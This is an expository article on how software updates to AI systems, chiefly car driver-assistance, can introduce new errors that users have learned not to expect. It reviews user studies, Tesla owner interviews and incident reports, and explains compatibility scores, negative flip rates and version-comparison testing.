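In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), Mohanty, Lim and Luther found that people had difficulty noticing a change of facial recognition model, although it affected their behaviour and performance. The participants used the models to identify historical figures in old photographs. Crowd workers used an older model and a recent update that its developer had certified as more accurate, and ten users of a historical photo website kept diaries while working with both. The study used real models rather than errors arranged by an experimenter, which makes it more realistic than CAJA.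 But the cause of these effects is harder to isolate, since two real models can differ in many ways besides where they fail.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, obtained a null result. Their participants judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw an AI model's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer. After 15 mushrooms, they were told that the model was being updated and had to wait ten seconds, so that the update would seem real. From then on, three groups saw the same predictions but different explanations, which resembled the old model's closely, moderately or hardly at all.

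The 361 participants who passed the attention checks noticed the changes in the explanations to some extent, but Wang and Yin found no reliable difference between the groups in how often people's final answers agreed with the model. A second experiment, on loan defaults, also showed no reliable difference in behaviour, but people's stated trust changed depending on whether the new explanations fitted their common sense about loans better or worse than the old ones.

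This is only weak evidence against Bansal and colleagues. All three groups received the same predictions, so any change in the model's errors was the same for every group. Participants never learned which predictions were wrong, so they had little chance to form a mental model of the error boundary. They could have formed a mental model of how the model reasoned, but only 98 of the 361 answered all three questions about its reasoning correctly, so most had no accurate understanding for the update to contradict. The experiment also had no group without an update, so it could not detect an effect that the announcement had on everyone.

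Among those 98 participants, the more someone felt the explanations had changed, the more accurate they tended to think the model had become, although they had received no feedback that could support this belief. This is only a correlation, but it is relevant to drivers because it suggests that some people take a visible change as a sign of improvement.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, examined this assumption more directly. Their participants watched a software agent move around a grid, where it earned points for collecting some coloured balls and lost points for collecting others or entering lava. Participants corrected its moves in five rounds, and after each round the system switched to whichever ready-made version of the agent agreed best with their corrections. They knew that an update could make the agent worse. Three of the four groups watched the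 old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The fourth, a control group, was only told of each update and had to accept it.

Updates often made the agent worse. In 74% of the control group's comparisons, the new version did better on the grid where the participant had corrected the agent, but its average score across 18 different grids was higher in only 65%. People's choices depended heavily on which grid they watched. When an update had lowered the agent's average score, people who watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing. People who watched them on a grid where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

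A driver could easily make the same mistake as the people in the 42% group. The commuter remembers that her car used to lose the lane in the rain. If the updated car holds the lane on a wet day, she may conclude that the whole system has improved, though she has tested it only where she knew the old version failed, and not on dry mornings.

Better demonstrations also led to better agents. After five rounds, people who had seen the largest differences had agents that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for those who had watched randomly chosen grids and 8.11 for the control group. The control group scored low partly because the design did not let its members reject a bad update.

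Solomon and colleagues measured how well people judge an update, not how well they work with the agent afterwards. Participants corrected the agent's moves only after it had finished a round, so they never had to step in while it was acting. Their corrections also helped produce each new version, which may have made them hopeful about it. A driver has no such stake in an over-the-air update, but she also doesn't get to watch the old and new software drive the same road side by side. Participants did get that kind of comparison, and those in the 42% group still kept most of the updates that had made the agent worse.

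## What happens to real drivers when their car's software changes?

Drivers adapt unevenly. In simulator studies, trying a new function improved people's understanding of one kind of function, but with another kind it only made them more confident. Some Tesla owners test each new release on roads they know, and one found that a dangerous fault had returned on his commute. None of this research measures how many errors drivers miss before and after an update, so it tests only parts of Bansal and colleagues' argument.

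### New functions in a simulator

The University of Iowa ran the closest experiment, published as *Do Drivers Require Education After Over-The-Air ADAS Updates?* (2023), where ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. In the university's NADS-1 driving simulator, 96 drivers drove a car whose adaptive cruise control gained either pedestrian detection or a function for traffic jams.

Kim's (2024) doctoral dissertation at Iowa, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, reports that the two additions had different effects. Drivers who had experienced the first kind of function, which warns of a collision or intervenes to prevent one, were more confident that they understood it but did not understand it better. Drivers who had experienced the second kind, which assists with the driving itself, understood it better but were not necessarily more confident.

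One possible reason is that drivers see some functions at work more than others. Pedestrian detection does nothing visible for most of a journey. If the car brakes once for someone crossing the road, the driver may feel she knows the function, although she has learned nothing about how it responds to a child, a cyclist or a person in dark clothes. A traffic-jam function works continuously while it is on, so she can watch it follow, stop and set off again. This is a guess, but it fits the six-month AAA study, in which owners' confidence rose more clearly than their knowledge of the system's limits.

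Kim's second study looked at what people carry over from a familiar system to a new one. People understood the new system better when the two shared features, and had difficulty when information was inconsistent. Suppose the commuter's car used to keep steering when she nudged the wheel to avoid a pothole, and an update makes lane keeping switch off when she does that. She can still use what she knows about starting the system and setting its speed, but after the next pothole she may believe the car is steering when it is not.

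This resembles Bansal and colleagues' result, since old knowledge helps where it is still true and otherwise interferes. But the Iowa studies measured understanding and self-reported confidence, and drivers in the AAA study who scored higher on a test of understanding did not react sooner to failures. Both updates also added a named function, so these studies provide little evidence of how drivers would cope with a retrained camera model that fails in new places.

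The simulator studies came from a project linked to Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center, according to StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology* (2024). The project also produced a tool for designers that measures how much an update changes a system. In *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, Gaspar, Carney and Mason treat the system as a network of connected components, including the driver, and compare the strength of the connections before and after an update to adaptive cruise control. They suggest that the comparison could show when drivers need more instruction. It should work best when an update adds parts or gives the driver new things to do. Retraining a model could leave every component and connection in place, so the system could start to make errors in different situations even if the network changed little.

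### Owners who test each release

Many Tesla owners have received a long series of software updates. Between February and June 2022, researchers led from Delft University of Technology interviewed 103 of these owners about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), a Level 2 system that extended Autopilot from motorways to other roads. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how they behaved at the wheel. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) uses the same interviews to examine when and why the systems were switched off.

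New software was one of the reasons. One driver tested every update on the same stretches of road. If the car did something "really bad" a few times on one of them, the driver stopped using FSD Beta there until the next release, then tried again. Another stopped using the system altogether after a bad update and waited for the next one. A third saw little point in driving the same area again without an update, because the car would behave much as before.

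Unlike the commuter in the invented example, these drivers tie their beliefs about the car to a software version, so each release gives them a reason to reassess those beliefs. This also helps them drop distrust that is no longer warranted. For example, a driver who stopped trusting the car at a junction in March might try it there again after an April update.

How much drivers learn about an update depends on where they test it. A driver who goes back only to the places where the old version failed can misjudge the update, as many people in Solomon and colleagues' experiment did. A fixed route that also includes places the old version handled well is better. One interviewee used planned routes on which they already knew how the car had performed, and another had an app that picked destinations at random from a couple of hundred addresses in town.

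Even a good test route covers few of the situations a driver meets in a year. Suppose the commuter's route contains 50 dry-road situations, and the updated car errs at random in 1% of such situations. She then has about a 60% chance of finishing the route without seeing an error, and she would need about 300 situations for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the errors depend on the place, such as an exit with an odd lane marking, she learns much more about those 50 places from one drive but nothing about the others. In both cases, she can't learn how the car handles rain from a drive on dry roads.

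The testers are also unusual. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited interviewees through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Tesla chose who got FSD Beta, favouring presidents of owners' clubs and drivers with high safety scores, and warned them by email that the system might "do the wrong thing at the worst time". Nordhoff and De Winter kept only reasons that came up at least five times, so more than one or two people linked their use of the system to new releases. But the interviews can't show how common the habit is, even among enthusiasts.

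Early Tesla owners showed the same enthusiasm in a survey that Dikmen conducted for a thesis at the University of Waterloo. Most of them checked several sources of information when their car received an update, though not the owner's manual. Owners like those in the Delft survey, some of whom didn't know that their car could keep its lane, seem unlikely to do this.

### Switching the system off after a change

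Some drivers respond to a change they dislike by using the system less. In the interviews, several linked what drivers call phantom braking, when the car suddenly brakes hard with nothing in its way, to Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone. One driver experienced it so often after the change that they used the system only when no other cars were near. Another stopped using the system for about a month after their car dropped from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a clear day with traffic behind.

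The drivers' explanation may be wrong, because they could see that the car braked but not why. A driver who has read online that cameras cause phantom braking will also probably notice it more. But nobody can overlook hard braking on a motorway, so these drivers knew at once that something was wrong. The commuter's new errors on dry roads are much easier to miss.

An update that makes the car more careful can also lead people to use the system less. FSD Beta used to roll slowly through stop signs, as many American drivers do. After the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, intervened, Tesla made the car stop completely. One interviewee used the system less because the stops were so long. The car had become more correct by the usual standard, since rolling through a stop sign is illegal, but the driver judged it worse because other motorists expect a car to move off promptly.

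A driver who switches the system off avoids its errors but also loses its benefits. Whether this makes her safer depends on how well she drives without it, which the interviews don't measure. Drivers who keep using the system as before are more worrying for joint performance. They are also the least likely to mention an update in an interview, since they may not have noticed that anything changed.

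### Where drivers have stopped watching

The interviews include many drivers who watch closely in some situations and relax in others. With Autopilot, 46 of the 103 people described looking away from the road or otherwise failing to monitor the car, 21 described driving with no hands on the wheel, and 15 described mind wandering or falling asleep. With FSD Beta, only two mentioned driving hands-free, and people described gripping the wheel and not daring to look away for half a second. One driver rated their attention at 80% of normal with Autopilot and 200% with FSD Beta.

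These counts include only the people who brought up a subject, so the true numbers could be higher. The interviewees also used Autopilot mostly on motorways and FSD Beta mostly in towns, where anyone would pay more attention. But much of the difference seems to come from experience. They had used Autopilot for 26.8 months on average and FSD Beta for 8.1, and many said they relaxed because Autopilot had proved reliable over time.

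Their beliefs could be very specific. One driver switched Autopilot off at a particular motorway corner where the map was wrong, then switched it on again afterwards. Another thought phantom braking was almost impossible on a divided road at night, because there were no shadows and no oncoming traffic, and sometimes sat cross-legged in the driver's seat under those conditions. This mental model may well have been accurate for the software of early 2022. It would become dangerous if a later version began to brake, or to steer badly, on empty roads at night, because a driver with both feet on the seat would take longer to reach a pedal.

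Drivers adjust their posture to known faults in other ways too. Several kept their right foot over the accelerator rather than the brake, so they could keep the car moving if it slowed for no reason. This makes sense as long as the car's typical error is needless braking. If an update fixed that but made the car brake too late for stopped traffic, the driver's foot would be over the wrong pedal, and this habit would delay her even if she was watching the road and understood the problem at once.

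Drivers also trust the systems more on roads they know. Some interviewees avoided using them in unfamiliar places, and several paid least attention on routes they drove often. One was talking to a passenger on such a route when a large block of styrofoam appeared ahead. The car did not react and ran over it. No update was involved, but the driver failed to catch an error on a road where they had stopped expecting one, as the argument would lead us to expect.

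### The lane divider on a Seattle commute

The best-documented report of a fault returning after an update concerns a single driver in Seattle, but it began with a fatal crash in California. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang's Tesla Model X hit a lane divider on a motorway in Mountain View with Autopilot on, as The Truth About Cars' *Hold the Line* (2018) reported. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash and made no emergency manoeuvre, according to US crash investigators' preliminary findings, summarised in IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*.

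A few days later, a Model X owner who posts on Reddit as Beastpilot noticed that his own car was steering towards a divider on his commute, where a carpool lane splits off to the left. Mayersen, in *Tesla Autopilot is steering towards lane dividers again*, retells what followed:

| When | What happened in Seattle |
|---|---|
| Days after 23 March 2018 | The Model X steers towards the divider, and the driver tells Tesla |
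| Several weeks later | An update arrives and the fault stops |
| October 2018 | The Model X steers towards the divider again, and he tells Tesla again |
| A few weeks later | Another update arrives and the fault stops |
| March 2019 | His next car, a Model 3 that had given no trouble there, steers towards it after update 2019.5.15 |

Tesla did not reply to either of his reports. He posted a video of the last episode and wrote in its title that the car had worked fine for six months. Given the October episode and its repair, the period was closer to four or five months, but even that is long enough for a daily commuter to pass the divider many dozens of times and form a firm belief about how the car handles it.

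The divider looks like a negative flip, a case that the old software got right and the new software gets wrong. In the video Robitzki describes in *Video Shows Tesla Autopilot Steering Toward Highway Barriers*, the Model 3 passes the divider correctly several times before it heads for the metal barrier and the driver has to intervene. So the new version failed only sometimes at this spot, and a driver who tested it there once or twice after the update could easily have concluded that it handled the divider correctly.

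This driver caught the error partly because he had seen it before. He knew where it happened, had complained about it twice and was recording the car's behaviour. Someone who had moved to Seattle that winter and bought the same model would have seen it pass the divider without error every working day for months. Everything she had seen would have justified trusting the car, and her trust would have been highest just when the update made it wrong.

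The case is much weaker evidence of what caused the fault. The driver inferred from the timing that updates removed the fault and brought it back. Tesla had not commented by 22 March 2019, and outsiders cannot see what changed in the software. The fault appeared in spring, autumn and spring again, so the angle of the sun on his afternoon drive or the state of the road paint might have contributed. He had also changed cars, although the Model 3 also went through a trouble-free period before software version 2019.5.15. The software is still the most natural explanation, because the fault started or stopped around the time of an update several times.

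Version 2019.5.15 of Autopilot may have prevented many more errors than it caused, or it may have been a bad release, so the case can't confirm that a more accurate system led to worse joint performance. There was also no crash, since the driver corrected the car. The case does support the narrower claim that an error can return at a place where months of good behaviour have given a driver reason to relax.

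Huang's crash is sometimes told as part of the same story. Mayersen notes that Teslas had already passed that spot in Mountain View 85,000 times on Autopilot, and suspects that this had lulled Huang into a false sense of security. But Huang had only his own trips to learn from. The 85,000 trips came from the whole fleet, on whatever software versions those cars were running, so the total doesn't show that an update had changed how Autopilot handled the divider before he died.

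Mayersen also suggests that a manufacturer could simulate every reported error before each release. That might have caught the fault in Seattle, because the driver had reported it. It would not have protected anyone at a divider that the old software had always handled correctly, because nobody would have had a reason to report it.

### Learning the car's warnings

Drivers learn some features of their cars faster than others. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, an IIHS study, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 people who had never used partial automation before. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 in everyday traffic for a month. The researchers studied what they did before, during and after Autopilot's attention reminders, which escalate if the driver doesn't respond, until the car slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot.

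Over the month, the drivers responded to the reminders more quickly, and fewer sequences escalated in the second half of the study. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, which set off more first reminders. In effect, they learned how long they could look away before getting a reminder and how quickly they then had to react. The 14 drivers still had 16 lockouts in total, though fewer as time went on.

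Drivers learned this in only weeks, while the owners in the AAA study still misjudged many limits after six months. The reminders are easier to learn from than steering errors. A driver who keeps looking away will trigger a reminder on almost any trip and know immediately that she has gone too far. Steering errors are rare and don't give her that immediate warning.

The software did not change during the study, so the study shows only what an update to the reminders would have to take into account. If the car began to wait longer before the first reminder, these drivers would probably find out within days and look away for longer. If the wait became shorter, they should learn to look away for less time, after a burst of reminders and perhaps some lockouts. Mueller and colleagues are optimistic about this ability to learn, because it means that drivers can learn safer habits from strict safeguards.

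It also means the number of lockouts is a poor measure of attention. In this study, lockouts became rarer while drivers spent more time looking away, so an engineer who watched only lockouts would have thought supervision was improving.

### A near miss in 2026

Driver-assistance systems have improved greatly since the interviews, so drivers now have fewer failures to learn from. A 2026 account illustrates this, though it is only an anecdote. In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch*, the site's editor, Fred Lambert, describes driving at night on an empty motorway in Quebec with version 14.3.6 of Tesla's FSD (Supervised). The car was travelling at 110 km/h on dry, freshly painted road when it signalled and began to pull towards an exit it had already passed. He took the wheel before it reached the ditch.

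He had driven thousands of kilometres in such conditions without having to touch anything, and he thought the system worked best on an empty motorway at night. He was still ready to take over, perhaps because he had published an article that summer about how complacent the system was making him, which few owners do.

According to Tesla's release notes for this version, the company had upgraded a stage of the neural network's training. Drivers have the most trouble predicting the effects of this kind of update. But the account doesn't show that the previous version would have handled the exit correctly. The fault may have existed for months and appeared only at a particular combination of speed and position. The account is evidence that drivers relax where a system has worked well for them, but it only weakly suggests that an update can make that trust misplaced.

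Lambert puts the distance between critical interventions at a couple of thousand miles. At that rate a driver can hardly tell from her own experience whether a new version is safer. Suppose the old software needed a critical intervention every 2,000 miles on average and the new version needs one every 1,000. If these events occur at random, she has a 59% chance of at least two in her first 2,000 miles with the new version, compared with 26% over the same distance with the old one. Two interventions in 2,000 miles are therefore only weak evidence that the update made the car less safe. She may well be using another version before she has driven far enough to know.

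### What crash and disengagement figures leave out

A manufacturer has far more data than any driver, but its figures can mislead if it counts the wrong thing. Electrek points out that disengagements, the times the system is switched off during a drive, become rarer both when the software improves and when drivers stop intervening. Tesla publishes nothing that would let outsiders distinguish the two causes.

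In the invented example, a company that judged the update by how often drivers had to step in would call it a success, even though the commuter misses more errors than before. With the old software, she corrected 373.5 of the car's 400 errors. After the incompatible update, she corrects 151 of 200 over the same distance. Her necessary interventions fall by about 60%, but the errors she misses rise from 26.5 to 49.

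Crashes are a more direct measure of safety, but the data on them are also limited. Electrek reports that Tesla notified NHTSA of a record 207 crashes involving Autopilot or FSD in a single month. Risk is hard to judge from that number without the distance driven, because more driving with these systems can lead to more crashes even if each mile becomes safer. The description of what happened is blacked out in 99.9% of the 3,763 such reports that Tesla has filed since 2019, so outsiders can rarely read how a crash happened.

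To blame a crash on an incompatible update, an investigator would have to know which version the car was running, how the previous version behaved in the same situation, and what the driver expected the car to do. Replaying the recorded sensor data through the older software could settle the second point, if the manufacturer kept both the data and the software. Logs can show where the driver's hands were, and a cabin camera may show where she was looking, but neither records what she expected. Asking her after the crash is unreliable, since she now knows that the car failed and may be facing a claim for damages.

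Her earlier trips would be better evidence. If the logs showed that she kept her hands on the wheel in rain and took them off on dry roads, both before and after the update, researchers could infer her mental model without asking her. The logs could also show how long the habit lasted after the errors moved to other conditions. From that, researchers could count the errors an experienced driver fails to catch before she learns the new version, which neither the simulator studies nor the interviews measured.

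## How can the compatibility of two software versions be measured?

A developer can run the old and new versions on the same test cases and count the negative flips, the cases that only the old version gets right. The usual measures turn this count into a percentage. For a car, that percentage can look excellent even when the driver and car together do worse after the update, because it gives an error on a road the driver is watching the same weight as one on a road she has stopped watching.

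### Compatible with one driver or with all of them

Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if it adds no errors where that user trusts the system. Let *h₁* be the old version and *h₂* the new one. As before, *m*(*x*) means that the user trusts the system in situation *x*, and *A*(*x*, *u*) means that *u* is an appropriate action there. The condition is

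for every *x*: if *m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h₁*(*x*)), then *A*(*x*, *h₂*(*x*))

A globally compatible update adds no errors anywhere the old version was right, whether or not anyone trusted it there:

for every *x*: if *A*(*x*, *h₁*(*x*)), then *A*(*x*, *h₂*(*x*))

Global compatibility implies local compatibility with every driver. If the new version is right in every situation where the old one was, it is also right in the subset of those situations where a particular driver trusts it. But local compatibility with one driver does not imply global compatibility. Suppose an update adds a single error, on a wet road with fresh paint. The commuter distrusts her car on all wet roads, so the update is locally compatible with her mental model. It is not globally compatible, however, and a neighbour who trusts the same car in the rain could wrongly rely on it there.

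Bansal and colleagues suggest aiming for global compatibility when a system has many users, because tracking each user's mental model or giving each user a different version may be too difficult. The drawback is that developers then also avoid new errors that would have surprised nobody. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) focuses instead on how an update affects individual users.

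Most real updates can't satisfy either definition, and the local one also assumes that a driver either trusts the car completely in a given situation or not at all. The commuter misses 5% of the car's errors even on wet roads, where she distrusts it. An update that added 50 errors there would count as locally compatible, but she would miss 2.5 of them on average.

### The compatibility score and the negative flip rate

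To compare updates that do add errors, Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score. Of the cases the old version got right, it gives the share that the new version also gets right:

*C* = Σ *A*(*x*, *h₁*(*x*)) × *A*(*x*, *h₂*(*x*)) / Σ *A*(*x*, *h₁*(*x*))

Here *A* is 1 for an appropriate action and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all test cases. An update that introduces no new errors scores 1.

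Under Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is 0 only if the new system is wrong in every case the old system got right. They also say that the score will be 0 if all the new system's errors are new, but this does not follow from the formula. In their medical example, the old system is right about 950 of 1,000 patients. If all 20 of the new system's errors are new, it is still right about 930 of those 950, and the score is 0.98.

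If the old version has accuracy *a₁* and the new one *a₂*, the score cannot fall below 1 − (1 − *a₂*) / *a₁*. Any two accurate versions will therefore have a high score, however little their errors overlap. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) noticed this problem in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* and proposed also reporting the share of the new version's errors that the old version made too. In the medical example this share is 0, which is probably what the remark about the score was meant to express.

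*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate, which is the number of negative flips divided by the number of *all* test cases, or *a₁* × (1 − *C*). Some later researchers use the same name for the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right, which is 1 − *C*. The two rates are nearly equal if the old version was right 96% of the time, but if it was right only 10% of the time, the second rate is ten times the first.

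In the invented driving example, the old software handles 9,600 of 10,000 situations correctly. Suppose the incompatible update repeats all ten of the old version's dry-road errors and adds 50 new ones, while all 140 of its wet-road errors are ones the old version also made. The update then produces 50 negative flips, the fewest possible given the error totals for each kind of road.

| | Incompatible update | Compatible update |
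|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Negative flips | 50 | 0 |
| Compatibility score | 0.995 | 1 |
| Negative flip rate | 0.5% | 0% |
| Share of errors the old version made too | 75% | 100% |
| Uncaught errors (26.5 before the update) | 49 | 16.5 |

A developer who saw a score of 0.995 would probably release the update, and the commuter's uncaught errors would nearly double. The share of old errors gives more warning, since it shows that a quarter of the new version's errors are new, but it doesn't show that all of these new errors fall on roads where she relies on the car.

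The incompatible update looks quite ordinary by another measure. Yan and colleagues calculate a relative rate, which compares the actual number of flips with the number expected if the two versions erred independently. This rate is 26% for the update in the example, and it was 30% when they trained the same image classifier twice on the same pictures.

### Weighting flips by what the driver would miss

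Suppose another update also caused 50 negative flips, and so also scored 0.995, but all the flips were on wet roads. The commuter would miss only 2.5 of the new errors, compared with 35 if they were on dry roads. A measure for driving therefore has to weight each flip by how likely the driver is to miss it and by how much harm it would do if she missed it.

One way to write such a measure is the following, an illustration made up for this example and not an established standard:

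*H* = Σ₋ *s*(*x*) × (1 − *c*(*x*)) − Σ₊ *s*(*x*) × (1 − *c*(*x*))

The first sum runs over the negative flips and the second over the positive flips, the cases that only the new version gets right. *c*(*x*) is the driver's catch rate in situation *x*, which reflects how much she relies on the car there, and *s*(*x*) is the typical harm of an uncaught error. A positive *H* means the update does more harm than good as long as drivers keep their habits. If all errors are equally harmful (*s* = 1), the incompatible update's 35 extra uncaught errors on dry roads and 12.5 fewer on wet ones give an *H* of 22.5, which matches the rise in uncaught errors from 26.5 to 49.

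Including these weights in the compatibility score would keep the result between 0 and 1, but it would obscure the 35 uncaught errors. The weighted score would be 0.992, which still looks excellent, because both versions handle thousands of other situations correctly. The sum is more useful if the developer compares it with the harm the old version already did.

Positive flips also need to be counted, because they cancel out some negative flips. Suppose the updated car made its 140 wet-road errors in wet-road situations that the old car had handled correctly. There would be 190 negative flips instead of 50, and the score would fall to 0.98. But the commuter, who thinks of all wet roads as alike, would still miss 49 errors, and *H* would still be 22.5. So a lower compatibility score does not always mean a worse update for the driver.

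The weights are hard to find. A manufacturer could estimate catch rates from records of where drivers looked and when they took over, though these records would describe drivers used to the old version. Drivers also differ, and the same update helps someone who watches equally closely everywhere, so a manufacturer might calculate *H* separately for groups of drivers instead of for one average driver.

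*Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) defines the negative flip rate for a chosen distribution of test cases, so a developer could give dry motorways more weight by including more cases from them. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) lists other variants, including measures based on true positives and false negatives. Distinguishing between types of error would be useful in a car, where overlooking an obstacle is a different kind of failure from braking for no reason.

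### How compatible is ordinary retraining?

Early studies found that retraining a model in the usual way can produce many negative flips. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, without asking the second to be compatible with the first. They repeated this 500 times for each of three prediction tasks, with two types of model, and found these average compatibility scores:

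| Task | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.40 | 0.76 |

In the worst of the six comparisons, the second classifier was wrong in 60% of the cases the first had got right. Yet in all six, the second classifier had a higher area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks risky cases above safe ones.

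A better ranking does not guarantee more correct decisions, however. With a score of 0.40, the second classifier can be at least as accurate as the first only if the first was right in at most 62.5% of cases. Some of these updates may therefore have lowered accuracy at the cut-off that turned risks into yes-or-no predictions. Two hundred examples is also a very small starting set, so a mature product should score higher.

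Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on the same 6,000 examples, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Average accuracy was 70.5% for both models, but the second failed on 5.5% of the cases the first had got right. Different pairs disagreed on different cases, and over many pairs about 800 of the 1,973 test cases flipped at least once. If driving software behaves similarly, each retraining could change some of the situations it gets wrong, even when the engineers add no new data.

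Yan and colleagues found the same with much larger image classifiers. Two copies of one network, trained from different starting values, were both right on 78.3% of the test pictures, and only one was right on 10.4%. If each copy was right on half of that 10.4%, about 5.2% of all the pictures were negative flips. Plain retraining of a smaller network produced negative flips on 6.44% of pictures. Replacing that network with larger, more accurate ones still produced them on 4.0% to 4.9%.

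Adding new categories to a classifier increased its errors on the old ones. A network trained on 500 categories misclassified 19.3% of pictures from them. A network trained on 1,000 categories, including those 500, misclassified 23.7% of the same pictures, and 8.05% were negative flips, which the first network had classified correctly and the second did not. If a car maker trains its cameras to recognise more kinds of object, they might also make more errors on the original kinds.

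The losses can be concentrated in a few characters. In another of Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, a model for reading printed and handwritten characters improved from 64% to 77% accuracy after training on more data, some of it deliberately mislabelled. Its accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, partly because the researchers had swapped some labels of "0" and "o". But accuracy on the capital Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although they had not changed its labels.

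Recent results show that language models still have this problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of four families of openly available models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. They tested five updates on six sets of questions in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in all 30 the new version got some questions wrong that the old one had got right. These losses ranged from 2.6% to 55.2% of formerly correct answers, so the compatibility scores ranged from about 0.97 down to 0.45.

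The high loss figures come from tasks the old model was bad at. Where the loss was 55.2%, the old model had solved only 449 of 5,000 problems, so some of its right answers may have been lucky. The case with the 2.6% loss is closer to that of a driver-assistance system, because the old model had already solved about nine in ten problems.

*MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips in language-model updates that brought smaller gains. If the same is true of cars, frequent releases with small improvements would be the least compatible. Going back to an earlier version can also cause negative flips. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), where language models judged the relevance of search results, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

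These studies show that accuracy does not guarantee compatibility, but none of them counted flips in car software, so their percentages should not be applied to driving.

### What is harder to compare in driving

A test can mark a classifier's answer right or wrong, but a driver-assistance system produces a trajectory, a planned path with a speed at every point. Two versions will almost never produce exactly the same trajectory, so engineers have to decide how large a deviation counts as an error. If the limit is 30 cm from the centre of the lane, a change from 29 to 31 cm is a negative flip and a change from 5 to 29 cm is not, although the driver would notice only the second. *MUSCLE* found many flips in conversation summaries scored on a continuous scale, because such scales register even small changes. A useful comparison therefore includes the size of each change as well as the number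 of flips.

More than one action can also be right. When a lorry joins the motorway, the car may slow down to let it in or move to the next lane. If the old version did one and the new version does the other, a test that requires them to match would wrongly count the change as an error. A test that checks only for safe distances would accept both actions. But the commuter may have learned that her car slows down here, and she may take over in alarm if it starts to change lanes instead. The compatibility score would not reflect her surprise, because neither version made an error.

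The main difficulty is that every action changes what happens next. If the new version brakes half a second earlier, the car reaches the next junction later, perhaps when the light is red, and meets different traffic from then on. The two versions no longer face the same situations, so their results can't be compared case by case. Engineers can limit this problem by starting both versions from the same moment and comparing only the next few seconds. For longer drives, they can compare how often each version fails on a given kind of road, but this doesn't show which individual cases had a different outcome.

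Comparing the parts of the software separately has the same problem. A car can drive worse after its camera model improves, because the part that chooses the steering has learned to work with the old model's output, including its mistakes. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies updates to the perception model of an end-to-end driving system, in which learned components handle every step from sensor data to driving actions. It measures compatibility mainly by how well the whole system drives after the update.

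Chance also makes compatibility harder to measure. Suppose both versions randomly fail the same simulated scene 5% of the time. If engineers run each version once, they will see a "negative flip" in 4.75% of such scenes even though nothing has changed. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making their language models always choose the most likely next word. In driving, other road users and sensor noise vary from run to run, so engineers have to repeat each scene and compare failure rates.

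### Testing one version against another

Engineers doing version-against-version testing run both versions on the same scenes, judge each outcome, and list the scenes where only the new version fails. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a check for learned world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. The paper treats a newly failing test as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault, because the test itself may be wrong. It also keeps every individual result, because a summary can stay the same when a test gets worse under one setting and better under another.

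Recorded drives are the most realistic source of scenes. Engineers feed the stored camera images to the new version and see what it would have done. This works well for checking, for example, whether the new version finds the lane line, and for seeing its first decision. After that, the images still follow the path the car took with the old version. If the new version would have drifted left, the images don't shift to match, so engineers can't tell whether the car would have corrected itself. If the driver took over, the rest of the recording shows the results of her driving, not the old software's.

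A simulator recalculates the scene after every action, so it can show what a mistake leads to. It can also vary a scene systematically. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a failure that an automated search has found in simulated driving, identifies its cause, and generates a family of related scenes. Engineers can rerun these scenes after an update to see whether the cause remains, has weakened or is gone. But a simulator reproduces only what its makers put into it. If it does not draw strips of tar shining in low sun, testing in it will not show that the new version mistakes them for lane lines.

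The choice of scenes matters at least as much as the method. To find the new dry-road errors, engineers have to include long stretches of driving in which nothing happened. Scenes where drivers intervened are easier to collect, because the car records them anyway, but they are not enough. In the invented example, the commuter corrected 370.5 errors on wet roads and only 3 on dry ones, so 99% of these scenes would come from wet roads. All of them would be errors of the old version, so none could be a negative flip. The new version would fix most of them and look like a clear success.

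For uneventful drives, nobody has checked whether the old version was right. Engineers can look for moments when the two versions disagree, but disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. Sheng and Lu tested how well differences between an old and a new model's answers identify negative flips on general-knowledge questions. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, a large difference identified the flips almost perfectly, with scores of 0.94 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When they included all questions, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because the new model had often changed a wrong answer. In the driving example, exactly one version errs in 300 situations, and in 250 of these it is the old one. People would have to review the disagreements to find the 50 where the new version errs.

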